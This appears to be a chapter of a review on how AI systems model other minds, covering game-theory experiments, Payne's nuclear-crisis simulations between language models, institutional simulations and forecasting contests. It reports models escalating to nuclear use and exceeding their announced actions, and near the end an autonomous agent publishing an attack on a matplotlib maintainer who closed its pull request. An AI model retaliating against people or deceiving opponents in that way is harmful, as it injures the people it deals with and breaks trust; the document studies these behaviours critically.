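In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. In Zheng and colleagues' version, both get 65 points if they cooperate and 35 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other gets 10. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

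In the coordination game *Bach or Stravinsky*, two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Over many rounds, people typically take turns.

*Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that language models "cooperate readily but coordinate poorly", and that neither larger models nor standard reasoning methods reliably help. The newest model it names as evidence is OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, and much of the evidence is older.

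The claim about cooperation fits only some of those models. In one of the main studies, by Fontana and colleagues, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, but Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. In another, by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected once. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) does support the general claim, finding that models are more inclined to cooperate than people are and resemble one another more than people do.

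But how often people cooperate depends on the experiment. Teo cites a study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-round games, compared with 37% for people. In the human experiment that Zheng and colleagues copied, people cooperated only about 10% of the time in one-round games, and 38% of the time when there was a 75% chance of another round. A system that expected 37% cooperation from those players in a single round would have greatly overestimated how often they cooperated.

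The evidence on coordination comes mainly from GPT-4, which chose its own favourite in every round of Bach or Stravinsky. When asked, it could predict that the other player would alternate. It coordinated significantly better once Akata and colleagues had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, so it could make useful predictions but hadn't been using them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with the tailor and the surgeon suggest that poor coordination isn't a lasting weakness of language models, though agreeing on a word with a copy of itself is easier than taking turns with a player who has different preferences.

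The claim about scale relies heavily on a benchmark called EgoSocialArena, where the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, a single model family from 2024, did about equally well. Slater and colleagues found success rates ranging from almost zero for the Claude Haiku models to 80% for GPT-5. This suggests that general progress does help, although GPT-5 differs from the older models in its training as well as its size.

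The doubts about reasoning have held up better. The textbook describes a 2026 study by Gong and colleagues in which models such as o3 and o4-mini tended to be less accurate on theory-of-mind tests when they reasoned for longer. In a word-guessing game called Decrypto, reasoning models did worse than older models not trained to reason. One kind of reasoning seems more useful. Kim and colleagues had models propose several hypotheses about what a character was thinking and reweigh them after each action. These models wrote less than leading reasoning models and outscored them on several tests.

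Training can encourage such reasoning too. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 700 of their difficult questions, rewarding it both for correct answers and for reasoning soundly from the story's events to the characters' thoughts. It then outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on all eight social benchmarks they used, six of which were not used in its training. All eight were multiple-choice, however, so the model never had to come up with its own account of someone's mind.

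## How do systems read opponents in simulated crises?

Language models playing the leaders of rival nuclear powers usually predicted each other's next move fairly well. They did worst when an opponent suddenly abandoned its earlier restraint, and some of those turns decided games. The models also escalated readily, but this is weak evidence that they expect people to be hostile, because the games rewarded escalation and the opponents were other models.

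### One turn of a nuclear crisis

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a preprint by a professor of strategy at King's College London. In its simulations, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented countries, one with better technology and more nuclear weapons, the other with a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

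On each turn, each leader picks one of 30 actions. Payne numbered them to measure escalation, but the models saw only descriptions in words. These are some of the rungs on his ladder:

| Value | Action | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete Surrender | Withdraw unconditionally and pay reparations |
| 0 | Return to Start Line | Go back to pre-crisis positions |
| 100 | Maximum Conventional Effort | All-out war without nuclear weapons |
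| 125 | Nuclear Signaling | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | Tactical strike on a military target |
| 725 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign | Several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Attack the capital and population centres |

Both leaders choose their actions at the same time. The one who picks the higher action generally gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. An action at 125 or above has a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that raises it by one to three rungs. Only the side that has the accident learns that the increase was accidental.

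Turn 19 of a 20-turn game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how a turn works. GPT-5.2 is losing. In the scenario, each leader is told that the other wants to overthrow its government.

1. **Reflection.** Each model judges the situation and whether the opponent does what it announces. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 had announced a nuclear threat (350) but launched only a conventional attack (80).
2. **Forecast.** Gemini points to this gap between words and deeds and predicts Maximum Conventional Effort (100). GPT-5.2 expects Gemini to expand its nuclear strikes.
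3. **Public signal.** GPT-5.2 announces an Expanded Nuclear Campaign (725). Gemini won't see the announcement until the turn is over.
4. **Private action.** GPT-5.2 chooses 725, describing the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident raises the action to 1000, which annihilates Gemini's side.

Gemini's forecast was 625 points too low even before the accident. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint but leaves open whether it meant to. On this turn, at least, GPT-5.2's signal matched its choice.

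### How accurate the forecasts were

| Model | Average error in points | Average bias | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

The three models did not share a tendency to overestimate their opponents' aggression. Gemini consistently forecast more aggression than its opponents showed, GPT-5.2 consistently forecast less, and Claude had almost no bias.

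The quality of the forecasts is harder to judge. The conventional rungs are close together, so a model that predicted border incursions (50) and faced all-out conventional war (100) was within 50 points. Near the top, a forecast one rung off counts as a miss. Payne doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move. That rule might have done well against GPT-5.2 in the games without deadlines, where it played steadily. Gemini also played ten of its 14 games under deadlines, compared with six for Claude, and GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with deadlines.

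The worst errors came when a pattern that had held for many turns broke. In a 12-turn game, Claude had nearly won by turn 11. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakness, and forecast a nuclear test (250). GPT-5.2 chose 850 and won. Claude had written that desperation might override GPT-5.2's restraint, but gave this too little weight in its forecast.

Claude and Gemini had learned what GPT-5.2 usually did but had not worked out when it would have a reason to act differently. The same mistake is easy to make with people. A councillor who has always abstained on school closures might vote against one when the vote is her last chance to stop it.

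### Projection and accidents

Payne also reports that models occasionally projected their own reasoning onto opponents. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but at higher levels it often went further than it had said. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", and Payne concludes that a model that valued restraint couldn't model an opponent that broke its word on purpose. But elsewhere GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude would jump rungs "when it suits them", which treats the jumps as deliberate. Payne gives examples of projection but doesn't count how often it happened.

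Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted the models to consider doing so. In Payne's examples, the opponents took the accidents as deliberate. He compares this to the *fundamental attribution error*, people's tendency to explain others' actions by their character instead of their circumstances.

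An opponent couldn't tell an accident from an attack on any one turn, but it could have allowed for the possibility of an accident. Payne's tables imply that models exceeded their announced actions by at least 50 points about 105 times. If he counted increases caused by accidents, as he does for turn 19, accidents could explain up to 44% of those cases. Some of the apparent deception in his results may therefore be accidental.

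This is the finding closest to Jervis's spiral, in which each side takes the other's moves as proof of hostility. But the silence about accidents has another explanation. Several models wrote that an accident had usefully made them look dangerous, and they had little reason to correct that impression while each side was trying to make the other back down.

### Concessions, threats and deadlines

No model chose any of the eight options for yielding to the opponent, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender, though models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action any model took was returning to the start line, which made up 6.9% of choices.

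Payne counted 285 explicit threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. He says that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the other 73% includes opponents who carried on as before. He also gives no de-escalation rate for turns without a threat, so the threats may have had some effect. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to follow through, which gave its opponents good reason to ignore them.

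Deadlines changed which models won. These records leave out the games that models played against themselves:

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |

GPT-5.2 lost all three of its games against Claude that had no deadline and won all three that had one. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. One scenario with a deadline includes a warning of an imminent attack and a statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action", which could make a model escalate even without a deadline. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a contest over mining permits, where its country's survival wasn't at stake. In that game, it reasoned that it was behind and had no later turn in which to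 recover.

### What the 95% figure means

Two of Payne's results are 95% (20 of the 21 games), and news reports have mixed them up. One is the share of games in which both sides reached *nuclear signalling*, which he defines as any action at 125 or above, and the other is the share in which at least one side reached *tactical nuclear use*, defined as 450 or above. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the figure for signalling, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* gives the figure for use.

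The figure for nuclear use may be too high because it counts everything above 450, including threats against cities at 850 and 950. Payne says models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three separate games and nobody went on to use a nuclear weapon in them, the true figure would be 17 games, or 81%.

Nuclear use was also much rarer per move than per game. Payne's appendix lists 28 choices at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, out of about 650 choices. Even if both players had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the share would be 11%. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of accidents and once because Gemini chose it.

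### Comparisons with human experts

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have escalated less in the same game. An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared people with models. In it, 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated teams facing the same decisions.

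The teams first set rules for when to fire and how to use a new AI-controlled weapon. They then planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts on 13 of the 21 possible actions, and GPT-4 did not on 8. But with only 21 human teams, the study could have missed fairly large differences.

Both models were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon. GPT-3.5 tended to let it fire automatically, and GPT-4 let it pick targets but not fire. On the second decision, the models favoured defence production and economic incentives more than the experts did, but showed no clear pattern of greater aggression. These results are more mixed than Payne's description of the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. When the models simulated longer discussions before deciding, their choices became more aggressive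 and closer to the experts', which implies that their direct answers were less aggressive than the experts' choices.

The models simulated the people involved poorly. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what a team chose. The simulated players also hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to debate. GPT-4 produced better discussions and less violent choices than GPT-3.5. This gives some support to the view that capability helps, although GPT-4 matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did.

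Also in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models play out 14-day crises among eight invented countries, with one model playing all eight in each game. Every model escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a game, according to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). The base version of GPT-4, the only model not trained on human feedback, was the most aggressive. This result is consistent with Payne's suspicion that such training explains GPT-5.2's restraint.

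### Tests since 2025

Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small open model, Mistral 7B. When they added fewer than 50 words telling the model to think about de-escalation, its average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. The instructions contained no new facts about the other countries, so much of the model's aggression seems to have come from how it approached the task rather than from a settled belief that the others were hostile.

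*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, asked eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, to advise real countries in single-question scenarios. In the 76 crisis scenarios, each model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8% and 23% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%), but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use (1.9%).

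Payne's rates are per game, which makes them look far higher than these. A game in his tournament had about 31 choices on average. If each choice had an independent 8% chance of being a nuclear threat or strike, 92% of games would contain at least one.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. They asked each question five times, shuffling the options each time, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how a model assesses an opponent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect a stereotype or a reasonable view of North Korea's strategy, and the benchmark has no correct answers that would show which.

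More realistic scenarios may also lead to more limited nuclear use. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a short commentary by Leo Keay for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes hundreds of simulated runs of future wars involving the United States and China. Nuclear strikes usually stayed limited, and they tended to begin when a side was about to lose a regional war, before its survival was in doubt. Keay says exercises with human players pointed to the same threshold, but the commentary doesn't include detailed figures, so it is hard to judge how close the match was.

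### Whether the models have a hostile view of people

Under Payne's rules, territory usually goes to whoever escalates more, and the scoring gives no reward for peace. The contest is zero-sum, so it makes sense to model the opponent as an adversary. Payne finds it alarming that no AI model ever made a concession, but conceding would usually have lost territory.

The briefings told the models that their opponents were hostile, so the models didn't have to infer it. One leader was described as erratic and "dangerously high" in risk tolerance, and the other's country as an imperialist power determined to keep its dominance. Claude didn't always accept such claims. When told that the enemy might launch within hours, it noted that the intelligence could be wrong and that acting on it might itself cause a war. Its first move was to return to the start line, and it later won.

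Nobody in the game can restrain a leader. There are no voters, and no ministries that might object to an order or refuse to carry it out. Allies appear only in the briefings, as onlookers who will defect if the leader seems weak. A real government's choices depend on all of these groups, so the tournament can't show whether a model understands them.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object that games between language models provide data about language models, not about human conflict. They suspect that the models escalate because public writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model that learned from such text might well overestimate how willing leaders are to use nuclear weapons. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for GPT-5.2's restraint in the games without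 deadlines, and nobody has tested it by changing the training text.

Two findings are better supported than the others. Claude and Gemini both relied too heavily on an opponent's past restraint when its situation had changed, which would be a mistake whether the opponent was friendly or hostile. GPT-5.2's behaviour also changed sharply between scenarios. Whether the deadlines or the wording caused this, a test in one setting can't establish how the model will behave in another. The findings about accidents are more doubtful because they rest on selected passages and the models had reasons not to mention accidents.

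Payne concludes that the models reason about credibility and reputation in ways a strategist would recognize, that they differ greatly from one another, and that simulations like his are useful only once researchers know where the models depart from human reasoning. He doesn't claim that the models see people in general as enemies, and he thinks 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every result. In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), he says that no one is handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT and that he is concerned about models that advise human strategists.

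## Do systems understand institutions and politics, or only individuals?

AI systems now forecast public events, including political ones, about as accurately as the best human forecasters, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. This accuracy is limited evidence that they understand institutions, because a forecaster can often predict what a ministry will do from its past decisions and the news. In simulations, language models have played individual policymakers fairly convincingly, but nobody in those simulations could enforce a rule against them.

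### Why a rule outlasts the official who applies it

An institution can carry on much as before even after all its members have changed. To predict what an institution will do, an AI system has to represent the institution's roles, which carry the same duties whoever holds them, and what people in those roles expect of each other. The system also has to represent who will act against someone who breaks a rule. This is often a *third party*, someone the breach didn't harm.

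Suppose the finance office holds its consultation in August, and the council's legal officer refuses to put the result before the councillors. An AI system with an obstacle model might advise the office to get her moved to another job. But her successor will have the same duties, and other people can object too. Suppose she, an opposition councillor, the diocese, a reporter and a retired judge in the village each have an independent 30% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one of them objects is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Removing her lowers it only to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, even if her successor never objects. If her removal looks like retaliation and raises the others' chances to 40% each, the chance of at least one objection rises to about 87%.

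Real objectors watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. In *What Is Law?* (2012), Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast argue that ordinary people can enforce a legal order by punishing wrongdoers, as long as some institution publicly settles which acts are wrong. Punishing someone requires a sacrifice and often works only if others join in. A merchant who cheats a customer loses little if only that customer stays away, but a public ruling lets all the customers stay away at once.

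A rule can therefore also stop working while all the same officials remain in their jobs. If councillors stop expecting anyone to challenge an August consultation, they may allow one even though each of them privately disapproves. A system that had data on every councillor's opinion, but not on what each expected of the others, would wrongly predict a challenge.

Joel Leibo and colleagues, in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), suggest that people often act by asking what someone like them does in a situation like theirs. What is appropriate depends on the role and the setting, and people learn it partly from what others punish. If this is right, language models may have an advantage in modelling this behaviour because they are also trained to complete patterns, though they would still lack the patterns that nobody writes down.

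### GPT-4 as a tax authority

*Exploring the opportunities and challenges of using large language models to represent institutional agency* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) put GPT-4 in charge of a meat tax in a computer model of European land use. Simulated land users compete for land, and the tax affects how competitive meat production is. GPT-4's target was to keep meat supply at its starting level, but it was not told that demand would rise for 70 years. At intervals, it was given its previous tax changes and how far supply had been from the target, and it could then raise or lower the tax by up to five levels.

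| Decision-maker | Tax changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Supply peaked about 140% above the target |
| Genetic algorithm | Large and irregular | Supply stayed close to the target |
| GPT-4, giving reasons before deciding | Mostly cautious rises, with pauses | Supply peaked 100 to 120% above the target, then came close to it |
| GPT-4, deciding before giving reasons | Inconsistent | Supply never settled at the target |
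| GPT-4, learning from experience | Small steps that grew over time | Supply reached the target smoothly |
| GPT-4, playing five roles | Never more than two levels | Worse than the agents that reasoned first or learned from experience |

The genetic algorithm searched for the best sequence of taxes over the whole simulation, which no real government can do. Its result mainly shows how much better the tax could have worked.

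Modellers usually represent institutions as outside forces that change a simulation's settings in predetermined ways. GPT-4 behaved more like an official. After raising the tax sharply once, it left the rate unchanged to let the market adjust, even though supply was still moving away from the target, and it slowed down when its measures began to work. Zeng and colleagues compare this with *incrementalism*, the political science theory that governments mostly make small, tentative changes.

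However, the researchers didn't test a rule-based agent, such as a program that raised the tax by one level whenever supply was too high. That program would also have moved in small steps, and it might have done just as well. They also didn't compare GPT-4's decisions with those of a real ministry, so the resemblance to human policymaking is based on their interpretation of GPT-4's explanations.

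Those explanations were sometimes wrong. Rising demand had mostly caused one oversupply, but GPT-4 attributed it to its earlier tax cut. It also repeatedly confused its target with matching supply to demand, so the researchers removed the demand figures from its instructions. When it had to decide before giving reasons, it once raised the tax by two levels even though it wrote that a moderate tax cut could help.

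In the five-role version, GPT-4 wrote a whole discussion between a policy analyst, an economist, a government official, a meat producers' representative and an environmentalist. The characters argued plausibly for their interests, and the official kept the changes small to avoid opposition. But the simulation covers only the conversation before a decision and leaves out the people who might enforce limits on it, such as a court where the meat producers could sue the official or voters who could remove him.

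### Whether agents do what their instructions describe

Simulating an institution also requires agents that reliably play their parts. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested this by giving language-model agents a task with a known right answer. They used the Hegselmann–Krause model of opinion, in which everyone moves to the average opinion of those neighbours who don't disagree with them too much:

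new opinion of *i* = average of *xⱼ* over neighbours *j* with |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| ≤ ε

Opinions run from −1 to 1. Suppose someone at 0.2 has neighbours at 0.1, 0.4 and −0.9, and ε is 0.9. The neighbour at −0.9 is 1.1 away and has no influence, so the new opinion is 0.25.

In the language-model version, 20 agents wrote posts about free markets and planned economies, read the posts of neighbours within range and wrote their updated views. The model turned each view into a number. With well-chosen instructions, Llama 2 followed the equation fairly closely. In one setting, where every agent was connected to every other, it put an opinion on the wrong side 11.8% of the time, but a minor rewording that left the meaning unchanged raised this to 44.0%.

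That was the largest increase among four settings, and in another the errors rose only from 15.5% to 18.4%. The rewording was also in the instruction for turning text into numbers, so the agents may have influenced each other just as before while the model converted their text into the wrong numbers. A researcher without the equation couldn't have told these problems apart, and there is no such equation for real councils. The models tested, Llama 2 and Llama 3, are old, though Ju and colleagues found that Llama 3 wasn't consistently more robust than Llama 2.

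### Gossip and public records

Large groups of language-model agents show some collective patterns. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024), 33,299 chatbots on a simulated social network formed communities around shared languages, and the English-speaking ones also grouped by what they posted about. People sort themselves in similar ways, but this kind of grouping doesn't require rules or anyone to enforce them.

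Enforcement is closer to the subject of Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*. They asked which ways of sustaining cooperation keep working as a group grows, and wrote the effect of a mechanism in a population of *N* as:

E(N) = Σ qⱼ(N) × Δⱼ(N) + interactions

Here *qⱼ* is the share of decisions that a piece of information reaches, *Δⱼ* is how much it changes behaviour when it reaches them, and the sum is over all the routes information can take.

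The first simulations used simple programmed agents. When a victim of bad behaviour told four randomly chosen agents, relevant gossip was available for 75% of decisions in the smallest group but only 1.3% in a group a hundred times larger. A public record was available for about 93% of decisions at every group size. Suppose that hearing about a partner's bad behaviour makes someone 50 percentage points less likely to help that partner. In the larger group, gossip would then lower the rate of helping by less than 1 percentage point, while the public record would lower it by about 46.

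The population at which gossip failed was proportional to the number of people each report reached multiplied by how long they remembered it. Doubling either one therefore doubles that population, which is not enough if a town grows tenfold. Wu and Xiao suggest that institutions can be understood as ways to preserve information and coordination as populations grow. This fits Hadfield and Weingast's emphasis on public rulings.

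In one game, language-model agents appeared to punish on behalf of others. Each agent decided whether to give something to a partner, and the main model tested always refused after one report that this partner had kept a donation for itself. A similar report about someone else had no detectable effect. The agent may have been enforcing a norm of sharing or just avoiding an unreliable partner.

Enforcement disappeared when the group grew. With 8 agents, one of them scripted to behave badly, there were ten punishments. With 64 agents there were none in 945 opportunities, because the reports no longer reached anyone who was about to deal with the culprit. A model of each individual agent would have missed this change, since the agents hadn't become more lenient.

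The wording of a report also affected how agents responded. They showed no sign of taking the size of the group into account when the report gave only the number of complaints, but they did when it also gave a percentage. Five complaints is 12.5% of a group of 40 but 0.5% of a group of 1,000, so a simulated council could treat the same petition differently depending on whether its clerk included the percentage. These results come from one kind of game, and one of Wu and Xiao's advance predictions about how a model would respond to percentages failed. The public-record experiment used programmed agents with fixed responses, so it shows what a public record can do for a group but doesn't show that a language model understands public records.

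### The Brier score

Forecasting contests test predictions against real events. Most of them use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the council will close the school, the score is:

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the school closes
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays open

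Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Someone whose 80% forecasts come true exactly 80% of the time will average 0.16 on them (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), however skilled they are. The average therefore depends on how uncertain the questions are, so comparisons between people and AI systems that answered different questions need to adjust for difficulty.

ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, converts the adjusted score into a *Brier Index*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes this as a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The formula is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a Brier score of 0.16 becomes 60%.

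### AI systems against expert forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and others are generated automatically from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often concern one-off events.

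Earlier in 2026, superforecasters were still clearly ahead of AI systems on market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters' Brier score at about 0.039 and the best AI system's at 0.059. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, but some of its objections to the claim of parity are sound. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters point out that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, that many questions concern weather, sport or finance, and that with so many systems entered, one may eventually come out ahead by luck. The Forecasting Research Institute also warns that extrapolating from the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

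Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid this problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI systems could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In its tournament from January to April 2026, a team of the ten best bots finished 1.25 points behind a team of ten professionals on 99 shared questions, where a gap of zero means equal accuracy. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20.03 points behind.

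According to Metaculus, the professionals still scored better on 64% of the questions, though the bots' wins were often by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals also beat every bot. These results are close to parity, so they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winner. One question was whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. But the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup covers only about four months.

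None of these results includes a separate score for politics. Metaculus's questions ranged from elections and law to sport and cryptocurrencies, and its analysis groups them by answer type. The bots were 3.47 points ahead on numerical questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, but 2.51 behind on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 behind on multiple-choice ones. Questions about votes and laws usually have a yes-or-no answer, so the near-tie may overstate how well the bots forecast politics. This is uncertain because there were only 63 yes-or-no questions and 9 multiple-choice ones.

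It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from more capable models. Metaculus ran many models with the same basic instructions and a news search. GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 against the other models, about the same as the older o3 (8.5) and less than GPT-5.1 (11.3), though the margins of error overlap. For the first time, none of these basic bots reached the tournament's top ten. Those places all went to bots with more elaborate ways of gathering and combining information, so those methods probably account for some of the progress.

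### Good scores without institutional knowledge

Suppose councils approve 90% of proposed school closures. A forecaster who doesn't know who votes or why can say 90% every time and average a Brier score of 0.09 (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81), far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Metaculus encourages something similar when it instructs its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly.

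Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues that this kind of analysis can replace much human judgement. The author accepts that language models lack the tacit knowledge people get from living, but says people often rely on judgement because proper research would take too long. An AI system can do a week of that research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. This partly answers the argument from local knowledge, but only when the facts have been published somewhere.

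A system can also rely on other people's understanding of an institution. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, which reflects what traders know about the institution. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates that none of 527 tested forecasters had beaten that price by 11 August 2026, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters hadn't either. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), which has not been peer-reviewed, makes a similar claim about two years of language models and finds no improvement with scale.

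In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, only the paper's own method significantly beat a baseline that used the crowd's estimate or past frequencies and no language model. This was a *backtest*, a test on questions whose answers were already known, so a model may have learned the answers in training or may find them through a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses, warns that most claims of AI parity with the best human forecasters have relied on backtests, and that live tournaments haven't reliably reproduced that parity.

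Some AI users seem to have beaten market prices. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes how one of Preseen's founders used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But many people are trying this, and reporters pick out the most successful.

### Predicting the effect of a changed procedure

Base rates become misleading when a procedure changes. If a new rule cut the approval rate for closures from 90% to 60%, a forecaster who kept predicting 90% would average a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. A system that understood the procedure should notice that the old rate no longer applied.

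For example, a group of councils might start requiring a two-thirds majority to close a school. Knowing this, finance offices may stop proposing closures that would win only 55% of the vote. The approval rate could then stay near 90% while the number of proposals halved. A system that understood the institution would predict this, and perhaps also more mergers negotiated in advance, while a system with a simple model of voting would predict that more proposals would fail.

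Researchers could ask systems for forecasts before the two-thirds rule takes effect, then compare councils that adopt it with councils that keep the old rule. They would need to ask about the number of proposals and legal challenges as well as approvals, and include a baseline that uses only past rates. They could also describe a trivial change to the systems, such as a new proposal form or a new legal officer. A system that understood the council would change its forecasts substantially for the two-thirds rule and very little for the form or the officer.

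Ideally, a lottery would decide which councils changed their rules. Otherwise, the councils that adopted a two-thirds rule might be those where closures were already unpopular, and a system could forecast fewer closures there because of that unpopularity rather than the rule. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes the same point about elections. A party may win because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory doesn't show that the party caused it.

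None of the contests and simulations above includes such a test, so their results can't establish whether AI systems understand institutions. The evidence on a related skill, conditional forecasting, is discouraging but old. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement, but in 2026 they thought the systems still trailed superforecasters on such questions.

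The institute is also using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times from that point, which they can't do with a council. But Freeciv's software enforces its rules automatically, so researchers can't use the game to test whether a system can predict which rules people will choose to enforce.

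## What happens when systems act among real people?

Some AI agents working among real people have been too hostile, and others too compliant. One published an attack on a volunteer who had applied his project's rules, while another gave discounts and free goods to customers who were teasing it. In controlled trials, however, AI systems changed people's opinions in text conversations more than champion debaters did. Persuading a stranger in a 15-minute conversation may take less social understanding than working with people who have rules to follow, colleagues to consider and memories of past dealings.

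### A contribution to matplotlib

Matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python, depends heavily on volunteers. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun sent the project a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code that a maintainer can accept or close. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act online for long periods with little supervision. Its change replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three places. According to *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's own log, this cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

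Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request because the task was for human contributors. The project had labelled it a "good first issue", a small task for newcomers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says he had found the speed-up himself and spent longer describing and measuring it than he would have spent making the change. He left it undone so that a beginner could learn how the project works, with help from a maintainer. He considers that effort wasted on an agent because it won't become a long-term member of the community.

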